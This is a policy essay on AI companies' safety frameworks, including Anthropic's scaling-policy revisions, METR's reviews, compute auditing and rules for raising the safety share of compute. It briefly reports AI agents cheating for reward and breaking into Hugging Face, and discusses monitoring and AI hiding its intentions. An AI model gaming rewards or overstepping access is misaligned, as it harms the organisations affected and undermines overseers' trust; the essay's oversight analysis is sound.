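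The later versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4. The table shows the higher threshold in all four versions.

| Version | What had to double | Baseline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Yearly progress of the world's most capable model, in effective compute | Average for 2018–2024, about 35-fold a year | At minimum, protection against model theft by states, and probably a written case that Anthropic had made the risk from misaligned models acceptable |
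| 3.0, February 2026 | Yearly AI progress that a model could make possible | 2018–2024 | Planned security projects, logging and alignment assessments, and a risk report with outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | The same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | That rate, and also the fastest sustained progress without such help | The same |

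Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold, which models would probably have reached first, but covered some of the same danger with a separate threshold for models that have the opportunity to sabotage important work.

The April revision is hard to classify as looser or stricter. The old baseline was the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, which nobody can change, although Anthropic's 35-fold figure for it was rough. The new baseline is how fast Anthropic would now progress without AI, which nobody can observe, so it depends on the company's judgment. But the revision may also have made the trigger easier to reach. In Anthropic's illustration of the April wording, an ordinary year brings 9-fold growth and a doubled pace brings 81-fold, so a year of 100-fold growth would meet the new test but fall far short of the old one.

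The April version also added a second way to reach the threshold, which was a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It narrowed the threshold too, by excluding acceleration that came only from extra chips or staff. Anthropic described the changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some were substantive.

Both of July's main changes made the threshold harder to reach. Progress had to double against two baselines instead of one. Continuing the trend also had to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, whereas in April this only had to be possible.

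Anthropic explained that it had been considering a case in which AI helps a lot while other sources of progress decline. Suppose a company's fastest progress without AI was 15 points a year. Good ideas have since become scarcer, so it would now make 7 points a year without AI, but it still makes 15 with AI's help. Under the April wording, progress is 2.1 times the expected rate, so the company has probably crossed the threshold. Under the July wording it has not, because its pace is no faster than before.

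That makes sense for a threshold meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic describes it, but less sense for deciding how much safety research to do. In this example, more than half the company's progress depends on AI systems whose work people may not be able to check, even though the overall pace hasn't changed.

The timing is also awkward, because the July wording took effect on July 8, a week before the July 15 date as of which Anthropic's August report describes its models. Still, Anthropic did not act as one would expect of a company determined never to meet its threshold. It publicly recorded the change and its reasons, included a section on the updated threshold in the August report, and declared the harder version met four months later.

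A less visible change, to how the policy treats borderline readings, may matter more. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Since version 3.0, the company has to act on the research threshold when it determines that the threshold has been met, so a borderline reading now favors waiting rather than acting.

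### The pause commitment

Version 2.2 described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it had detailed rules for the level of security Anthropic was then preparing. If Anthropic could not protect a model well enough, it would use temporary measures. If those failed, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

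In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with both plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

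Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, and only for models that cross the automated research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

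Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy. Both also require evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects it often won't have enough. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be hard to get. Since April, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it might pause in other cases, and in the current version it promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

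The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote to version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and this created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have read the policy as a promise to pause even if competitors didn't, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

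### What METR found in the risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found several faults in the argument. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a no. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is what a speedup trigger is supposed to detect.

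The missing answer looks more like carelessness than deceit, but the mistake was convenient for the developer. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR also published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to change the report. It advised readers to use the original review, which describes the report as METR first received it. Without that version, readers might never have learned what Anthropic got wrong.

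By August, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with what METR disclosed about the private one. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

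METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to anyone waiting for the threshold. A gap of 0.03 is small compared with the uncertainty in these measurements, yet under an all-or-nothing trigger it would determine whether the company moved any compute.

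Readers know about the difference only because Anthropic showed METR the private report, which its policy did not clearly require. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if it concludes that a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report has significant redactions. A company that concludes its model is below the threshold therefore also avoids having to get that conclusion checked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's board, has been able to demand a review since April, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

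### If competitors don't follow

Clauses about competitors date back to 2023, when METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies. METR suggested that a company might continue development if others were creating unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways to stop them. Karnofsky's essay recounts that the company was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its own development was no longer safe.

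Other developers have written similar exceptions. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

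If every company waits for the others, each can truthfully cite the others' inaction as its reason for waiting. But a clause that depends on other companies' actions can also spare them from moving alone. For example, three companies could each promise to raise the share of research labor they devote to safety once the other two had signed the same promise.

Competition is also a weaker excuse for refusing to move compute than for refusing to pause. A company that takes the compute from customers loses revenue, which may eventually leave it with fewer chips, but it does not immediately fall behind in research.

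Few policies commit companies to much. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern that work. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best existing practices would have reached 52 percent. Most of the policies lacked a capability threshold for pausing development. The scores measure the written policies, so a company with a high score could still ignore or rewrite its policy.

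### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky had pushed for the February revision for about a year because he had come to think that rigid commitments can do harm. Writing in a personal capacity, he says he doesn't regard the revision as a regrettable concession.

A commitment can bind a company to the wrong action. Anthropic's old policy led it to focus its security work on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. He takes some responsibility because he emphasized weight security himself.

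People may also follow a rule's wording while losing sight of its purpose, particularly if they think the rule is unreasonable. They may disagree about what it requires. Some at Anthropic believed the security standard required protection against sophisticated employees who were authorized to use the weights. Others believed it set a lower bar, which Karnofsky thinks the company would probably have met without its new data limits.

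Karnofsky's most serious objection is that commitments distort risk assessment. If a company has to stop when it finds a model dangerous, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model is safe. He thinks a report is easier to write honestly if it only has to describe the level of risk.

He also thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's protections against misuse fit that description, but protecting its models against state-backed attackers did not, so staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. Version 3 therefore moved the company's goals into a public roadmap, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. It can revise the goals but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them.

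Karnofsky argues that this keeps most of what made the old policy effective. In his experience, people acted mainly because leadership had publicly backed a goal, and anyone who endangered it could expect friction, embarrassment and a worse performance review. They rarely acted out of fear that training would be halted.

He does not believe any leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. Some companies would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the idea that they merely need to coordinate. He preferred to change the policy openly and early, because he thought dropping a commitment once it became inconvenient would have taught other developers that such promises mean nothing.

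### The critics' reply

Karnofsky says the critics expect companies to do the wrong thing when it matters most. They want early, rigid commitments, because a vague policy leaves room for motivated reasoning. They also ask why Anthropic should be the first to abandon its ambition openly, when it could have kept the old policy until it needed the exception.

Karnofsky concedes that the new policy requires reports and roadmaps but can't ensure they're good, and that a company with little interest in safety could publish useless ones. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' documents and press for better work, but they often can't see the evidence.

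Anthropic built its protections against misuse under the old policy, when failure could in principle have stopped a launch or a training run. Karnofsky credits the public goal more than that threat, but the company had both, so its experience can't show how well the goal would have worked alone.

Events since February offer some evidence for each side. By August, crossing the research threshold no longer required a pause, yet Anthropic's public wording still leaned toward the reassuring reading, so removing the harshest consequence did not remove the temptation to favor that reading. But Anthropic did declare the threshold met in November, which might have been much harder if the declaration had required it to stop training.

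Karnofsky's argument is strongest against promises that a company can't keep, such as near-perfect security within two years. A company can keep a promise to give safety a larger share of its compute, because it can always reassign chips. Doing so could still be a mistake if safety researchers had no good use for the extra compute, and a company could comply in name only by relabeling capability work as safety work. The pressure on the assessment would also remain, and it would grow with the amount of compute at stake.

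### Making a high reading cheaper

A mild first response reduces that pressure. If the first step moves 2 percent of all compute, it takes about $200 million a quarter away from other uses at Anthropic's recent spending rate, compared with $1.5 billion for a 15-point step. The company then has much less reason to argue over whether the speedup is 1.97 or 2.

An outside judge helps more directly, because the judge doesn't lose compute when the trigger fires. The judge would need to see the private evidence and publish a verdict that the company could not veto. The company could redact all the supporting evidence, leaving a plain yes or no that gives competitors little useful information.

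Evaluators also face pressure, since one that needs a company's permission to keep working there may hesitate to reach a verdict against the company's interests. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although they expected different terms in future. Anthropic's current rules bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company, warn against teams that depend entirely on AI developers for their income, and require the Trust to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A stronger rule would let the Trust or a government choose them.

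When it adopts the trigger, the company should also publish its baseline value and the margin of uncertainty it will accept. Version 2.2's burden of proof is worth restoring, so that a late, missing or ambiguous measurement counts as a crossing. This will sometimes produce false alarms, which is another reason to keep the first response small.

Definitions will still need to change, since Anthropic's trouble with this threshold seems genuine. A company could apply a threshold that is easier to meet immediately, but wait six months before applying one that is harder to meet. Under that rule, July's revision would have affected neither the August report nor the November declaration. During the wait, the company could publish its assessment under both definitions, so outsiders could see whether the new one changed the result.

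## Who can check that the labor moved?

Even if a company's trigger fires on time and nobody disputes it, the company could comply without doing any new safety research by relabeling work it already does. In Larsen and Dean's example of an AI company that isn't pacing, capability research uses 64 percent of all compute and other research uses 4 percent. If the company relabeled a quarter of its capability research as safety research, it could report a safety share of up to 20 percent without changing how it uses its compute.

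To catch this, an outsider needs a definition of safety research that different people would apply the same way, and records of what the chips actually ran.

### Research that serves both ends

Some relabeling would be deceptive, but a lot of it could be sincere, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. For example, developers train models partly by having people or other models rate their answers. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, as a way to get models to do what people want. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped turn language models into successful products.

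The same problem comes up with current models. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in partly on its agents' habit of cheating for reward. Training feedback that catches cheating should make a model less likely to break rules, but it should also make the model a better programmer, because it can no longer earn a reward by faking a test result. Two researchers on such a project could honestly disagree about whether it counts as safety work.

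Similarly, a tool that shows what happens inside a model might reveal that the model intends to deceive its users, or why a training run is going badly. Even a test for dangerous research skills can improve those skills if a company later trains a model to do well on it.

### Counting doubtful cases as capability research

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that limit capability research. Westover and Sheffield want a limit on these activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or reframe their work to escape the label. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

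A very simple definition that would do all this is to count everything an AI company does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield reject it because it leaves no compute for improving safety. They also value outside access to models, which spreads power and informs people about what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes some activities, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development." They suggest that dropping one or both of these exclusions would make the definition easier to apply if auditors found the two categories too hard to judge.

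They would much rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They care little about how the definition treats work that uses hardly any compute. They also don't claim that the label shows whether a particular project will improve capabilities, and they think nobody could reliably classify projects that way.

Under that approach, the project on training feedback would probably count as capability research, since it makes models better at programming. A study of whether one finished model hides its intentions would probably count as safety research. An interpretability tool is harder to classify, but if the team that trains new models can also use it, the cautious choice is to count it as capability research.

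When a company trains on its models' answers to customers, the compute that produced those answers both serves customers and helps build the next model. Larsen and Dean count this compute toward capability, which raises the total in their example from 64 to 66 percent. They do the same with research that helps both capability and safety. They admit they can't define capability research precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with the compute outside it.

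Over-counting capability research works well for a cap but less well for a trigger that requires a minimum safety share, because a company gets no credit for safety work that also improves its models. If half of a company's safety research also improves its models, the company would report a true safety share of 6 percent as 3 percent. It would then have a reason to replace some useful projects with ones that count. It could avoid this by reporting dual-use research separately, so that outsiders can see how much there is even though it doesn't count toward the minimum.

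A safety trigger needs a second boundary, between safety research and other work that doesn't improve capabilities. Otherwise, a company could satisfy a cap on capability research by moving a tenth of its compute from that research to designing a better shopping assistant, without learning anything about safety.

### Publishing the work instead

Lifland and colleagues try to spare auditors from having to decide whether work is really about safety. They propose a minimum for "transparent safety compute," and auditors would check that the company publishes all the code and results this compute produces, with limited exceptions.

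A company could spend this compute on capability research, but its competitors would then get the results for free. Anyone could read the work, so a flagrant violation would be easy to notice. The rule also lets safety researchers elsewhere check the results and build on them, whereas a company that only has to meet a percentage can keep everything private.

The difficult part of a publishing rule is its exceptions. Tan, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, suspected in May 2026 that AI companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can't publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. If he is right, a publishing rule would push companies away from the research closest to how they build their strongest systems. A broad exception for such work would bring back the argument about what counts. Some safety results are also dangerous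 to publish, such as a new way around a model's safeguards.

Publishing could also speed up the field. If a company releases a better form of training feedback, it gains no lead over its competitors, but all of their models may improve. Auditors still have to look inside the company, because published code doesn't show how much compute the research used. A company could publish a few small experiments and claim that they used far more compute than they did.

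Because of these problems, the rule probably works best for part of the safety budget. A company could publish most of its safety research and let an auditor with inside access examine the rest.

### Counting the chips

Any definition requires someone to measure the compute. Larsen and Dean propose a system of regular disclosures, which they developed with the AI Futures Project.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who started the job, what kind of chip it used and for how many hours. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data, and links to any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. Those links matter for automated research because one person's request may set off thousands of experiments that nobody looks at individually.

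The company then converts chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose safety researchers use 60,000 hours on old chips while capability researchers use 40,000 hours on chips that are three times as powerful. Safety gets 60 percent of the hours but only a third of the compute. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's Superalignment team used the company's oldest hardware, so a count of raw hours would have overstated its share of compute.

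Next, AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, checking for misuse, capability research and other research. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. In the example, idle chips make up 7 percent of compute, more than all non-capability research combined.

The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip conversion ratios, its estimated error rate and any discrepancy that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute really went to capability research, and readers could recognize such a project from its description, a sample of 30 would miss it only about 4 percent of the time:

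0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

If only 5 percent of projects were mislabeled, one report would include none of them about 21 percent of the time, and four independent reports would all include none only about 0.2 percent of the time. But the company writes the descriptions, so readers may not recognize a mislabeled project when they see one.

An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this into two jobs: confirming that the chips the auditor can see do what the company says they do, and confirming that the company has no other chips. The second job matters because even a perfect log of one data center is not much use if the company does its capability research in another.

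Outside records could help with the second job. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five leading developers use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An auditor could compare a developer's log with the providers' bills. This check would be harder at Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips and use many of them for other things.

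Customer privacy limits the first job. Some customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. For those customers, the log shows how much text the model processed but not what it was about, so the auditor can't tell directly whether the work was AI research.

### Is a 6 percent error small enough?

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under a lot of pressure to get around it. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure. No company has run the full system, so the 6 percent figure is an informed guess.

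If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, the error is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share, which was probably between 3 and 4.4 percent of all its compute in July. An auditor could then confirm a move from 5 to 20 percent with some confidence, but not a move from 5 to 7 percent, so a trigger with a small first step would be hard to audit.

Small changes would be easier to detect if the error stayed the same from one report to the next. A company that always overstated its safety share by three points would still report an increase of two points correctly. But if the company relabels existing projects as safety research, the error changes just when the trigger fires. The best defense is to start the disclosures well before then. The auditor could then compare several months of labels and ask about any project that was relabeled as safety research without a change in its code, data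 or staff.

The penalty for misreporting matters too. Larsen and Dean would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California already requires from large developers, then move it somewhere with more serious liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect executives and directors to check the numbers more carefully if a false statement could get them into trouble. The threat of liability wouldn't stop executives who were willing to lie, or employees who hid work from them.

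### What evaluators can see now

Outside evaluators already work inside the two companies that have published the most about their pace of progress. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

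Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the six independent evaluators publish. It can, however, require certain redactions. If the terms of METR's November assessment also applied to a check on the share of research labor going to safety, METR could probably report whether Anthropic had met its target even if the company redacted the percentage and all the supporting data.

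Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own a stake in or depend on the company they assess.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter a great deal for a trigger, because in Gan's scenario only 2.9 months remain after AI reaches the halfway level. A one-month delay would use up about a third of that time.

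None of this is an audit of the safety share, and no evaluator appears to have published a check of Anthropic's July figure. But Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor measurements like that one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This plan comes closer to what a trigger would need than any other commitment either company has made.

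Amodei has proposed a law that would require all frontier AI companies to give embedded evaluators similar access, and Lifland supports it. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and verify that the practices work as described. A lawmaker who also wants them to check a safety share should write that into the law, because an evaluator hired to examine safeguards may not have the time or the right to go through the chip logs.

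Evaluators with access may still not understand what they see. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even embedded evaluators may struggle to tell whether development is going safely. Six people can't read the work of thousands of agents, so they will need AI systems to do much of the checking, probably ones that the company under review doesn't control.

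### Checking the signal itself

An outsider may be able to confirm that compute moved but not that it should have moved. How hard it is to confirm that the move was warranted depends a lot on which of the five signals is used.

| Signal | What an outsider can check today | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Whether the date has arrived | Nothing |
| Capability milestone | Scores of public models | Most unreleased models |
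| AI research speedup | Trends in public models' scores | How much of the speedup comes from AI, without inside access |
| Estimated risk | The company's published reasoning | Whether the estimate is right |
| Warning incident | Incidents that someone has disclosed | Whether there were others |

Capability milestones are the best candidate after dates. Outsiders can test a public model as soon as it comes out, and Anthropic and OpenAI have now published their records of pretraining loss, which Kaplan says companies rarely share. Comparing loss across companies is harder because they don't all measure it on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for this. They also warn that a company can manipulate the measure, so technically competent auditors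 would need to review the company's training methods and data. Sometimes the auditors would have to train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had obscured. Even then, they might not agree on whether an unusual training method was an honest choice.

METR has shown that an outsider with enough access can estimate research speedup, but it took 11 weeks, and readers can't check most of the reasoning.

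Estimated risk is the hardest to verify. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. That argument is about rules that block a model until its developer proves it safe, but it also applies to a trigger, because an assessor who can't tell whether a safety case is sound also can't tell whether the risk is above 1 percent.

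### Cost, secrecy and small projects

A team of 100 auditors, each paid $500,000 a year, would cost about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic recently spent on compute. The larger burden is probably the time of the company's own researchers, who would have to label their computing jobs, answer questions and wait for rulings on borderline projects. A company can reduce this burden by having AI systems sort the routine jobs while people focus on the ones that use the most compute.

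Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Anthropic says it can't fully share compute and training information because of its commercial sensitivity. A report every two weeks might show competitors when a company had started a large training run. But in September Anthropic published its own research shares for July, so it evidently considers some figures of this kind safe to publish. A company could give the auditor current, detailed records and give the public rounded totals a month or two later.

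A more fundamental objection is that compute is the wrong thing to measure. Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but finds them "fairly easy to game." They can also fail when nobody is gaming them, because a project that uses little compute may turn out to matter more than one that uses a lot.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some evidence of this. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements found in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. About half of them could still have been developed under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. This is a problem for Westover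 and Sheffield's view that work with little compute is negligible, at least if companies respond to a cap by choosing their experiments more carefully.

Automation should make compute a better measure, though. The human thinking behind those improvements used no chips, but AI agents use chips to think, and a complete log would include that use. A project with only a few tiny experiments might therefore show up as a large one.

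Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding improvements doubles each year. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If both trends continue, the share of the company's compute needed for each such improvement will halve every year, and a cap set as a fixed percentage will gradually become less restrictive.

A company can meet its target for safety research with large projects that teach it very little. Using 2 percent of its compute to test one excellent idea may do more good than spreading 20 percent over weak ones. An auditor can't tell from chip logs whether the research is useful. Outside researchers could read a sample of the results every few months and judge whether those results would change how anyone trains or monitors a model. Their judgments would be subjective and probably late, which makes them a poor basis for penalties, but the researchers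 could still tell a company when its extra compute was being wasted.

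## Should the safety share jump at a threshold or rise gradually?

An auditor can confirm a large shift of compute more easily than a small one, which favors rules that shift a lot of compute at once. But under such a rule, billions of dollars can depend on a single measurement. A company could also raise the share gradually as the signal rises, or adopt a fixed minimum today without waiting for a signal.

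### Three rules and one reading

Let x be the measured speedup of AI progress and s the safety share of all compute. A constant floor ignores x. A company with a 15 percent floor promises

s ≥ 15%

A step rule holds the share at one level until x reaches a threshold, then jumps to another:

s = 5% if x < 2, and 25% if x ≥ 2

A ramp raises the share in proportion to the signal. This one starts at a speedup of 1, meaning no speedup, and stops rising at 3:

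s = 5% + 20% × (x − 1) / 2

METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The table shows the share each rule would require at those three values.

| Rule | Speedup of 1.5 | Speedup of 1.9 | Speedup of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Step | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Ramp | 10% | 14% | 23% |

If the company acts on its best estimate of 1.9 and the true speedup is 2.8, the step rule leaves its safety share 20 points too low and the ramp leaves it 9 points too low. The ramp's error is smaller because the share rises gradually with the estimated speedup instead of all at once at 2.

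The ramp also makes disputes over the reading matter less. At Anthropic's July–September spending rate, each percentage point of the safety share costs about $100 million a quarter. Changing the reading from 1.9 to 2.0 would therefore move about $2 billion a quarter under the step rule and about $100 million under the ramp.

On average, though, the ramp doesn't reduce what a company gains by understating its speedup. Suppose the true speedup is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, and the company can understate it by 0.1. Under the ramp, this saves the company one point of compute almost every time. Under the step rule, it saves 20 points one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, which also averages one point.

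I still expect less cheating if the share rises gradually, because people who would never distort a result for $100 million might do it for $2 billion. But small distortions would be routine and harder to notice.

### The case for a jump

A step is easy to state and to audit. Employees, journalists and regulators can all remember "25 percent at a doubling," and an auditor only has to tell 5 percent from 25. A ramp would keep producing one-point changes, which an audit with an error of 6 percent could not detect.

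A threshold can also help an organization focus, as Anthropic's did when the company tightened its misuse protections. A target of raising the safety share by one point each month seems very unlikely to do the same.

Some responses also can't be done partially. A half-built secure environment is of little use to safety researchers who need one for their agents, and an experiment that trains a large model with a safer method may need all its chips at once.

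Monitoring is a similar case, although it isn't safety research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the system OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring only half the agents would halve the overhead, but the unmonitored agents could misbehave unseen.

### Where ramps go wrong

A ramp changes the required share whenever the estimate is revised. The estimate for Anthropic rose from 1.5 to 1.9 over about six weeks this fall, and the ramp above would have raised the required share from 10 to 14 percent. The company would have reassigned chips mainly because its measurements had improved.

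AI agents can start work as soon as chips are free, but the number of people who direct them and check their results can't multiply every month. Keeping up is harder when total compute is also growing. If a company's compute grows fourfold in a year while its safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, its safety researchers get 20 times as much compute. Cuts to the safety share may be worse than increases, since a company that stops a three-month experiment halfway may learn nothing from it.

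Small shortfalls are also easy to miss. If a company owes 14 percent and delivers 12, the gap is within the audit error, so the company can fall a little short every month without a clear breach. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload," according to its registration statement, which Gan quotes. Its 6 percent safety figure relied on one week of best-effort labels. Records like these couldn't support a rule that changes the required share by a point or two at a time.

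A staircase avoids much of this. A company could require a safety share of 10 percent at a speedup of 1.25, 15 percent at 1.5, 20 percent at 2 and 25 percent at 2.5. At 1.9, the required share would be 15 percent, about the same as under the ramp, but the company would have to move compute only when it crossed a step. No single step would be worth more than about $500 million a quarter. An auditor would still struggle to confirm a 5-point step in one report, so the company should hold each level long enough for several reports to cover it.

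### Keeping the share from flipping

Suppose four consecutive readings are 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1. A simple step rule would set the safety share at 5, 25, 5 and 25 percent, and safety researchers would spend the year starting and abandoning projects.

A thermostat solves the same problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. A company could raise its safety share at a speedup of 2 and lower it only if the speedup fell below, say, 1.6. The four readings would then change the share only once. The gap between the two thresholds has to be wider than the usual change between readings. It doesn't need to cover METR's whole interval, because much of that uncertainty comes from choices, such as the baseline period, that affect every reading in the same way.

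The company could also hold each new level for at least six months, which suits the length of many research projects, or wait for two readings in a row before acting. But if readings are quarterly, waiting for the second takes three months, which is longer than the time left after the halfway level in Gan's scenario. It therefore makes more sense to require a second reading before a cut than before an increase.

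The strictest version is a ratchet, under which the share cannot fall unless an outside body approves. This protects safety research from a company looking for an excuse to cut it, but it makes an increase triggered by a false alarm hard to reverse and gives the company a strong reason to resist the first increase. Automatic review after six or 12 months would reduce both problems.

### The case against waiting

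All these rules give safety more compute as AI gets more capable or progress gets faster. Gan's paper on allocation concludes nearly the opposite, that the safety share should start high and fall.

A regulator starts from the usual split of compute, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. It tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe without reducing customers' services by more than 11.5 percent during the takeoff period. The best schedule Gan found that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, then lowers that share in stages until it returns to 5 percent when capability is halfway up the scale. This schedule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability.

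The next table compares this with rules that delay the shift. All the schedules keep capability research at 50 percent, and all except "No change" reduce service to customers by the same amount. The results for the falling and constant shares are Gan's, and the others follow from Gan's parameters.

| Schedule | Safety share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
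| Falls in stages | Over a third, down to 5% by level 0.5 | 51% |
| Falls once | 25.8%, then 5% from level 0.3 | 52% |
| Constant | 14.8% | 58% |
| Jumps at level 0.1 (month 6) | 5%, then 16.5% | 63% |
| Ramps up with capability | 5%, rising to 28% at the end | 66% |
| Jumps at level 0.3 (month 12) | 5%, then 21.4% | 69% |
| Jumps at level 0.5 (month 15) | 5%, then 29.4% | 72% |

The ramp does better than a jump in month 12 or month 15, but worse than a jump in month 6. The start date of the extra research therefore matters more than whether the share rises smoothly. A company that waits until month 15 can give safety a share of almost 30 percent, because customers have lost nothing until then, but starting that late cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points.

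Safety research is better done early, partly because it then protects more of the months ahead. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. In Gan's model, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month while the regulator is free to adjust both.

A constant safety share of 14.8 percent achieves 17 of the 24 points, so most of the benefit doesn't require such a precise schedule. The ranking also holds under the less alarming assumption that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. In that case, the best schedule of this kind lowers the chance to 14 percent.

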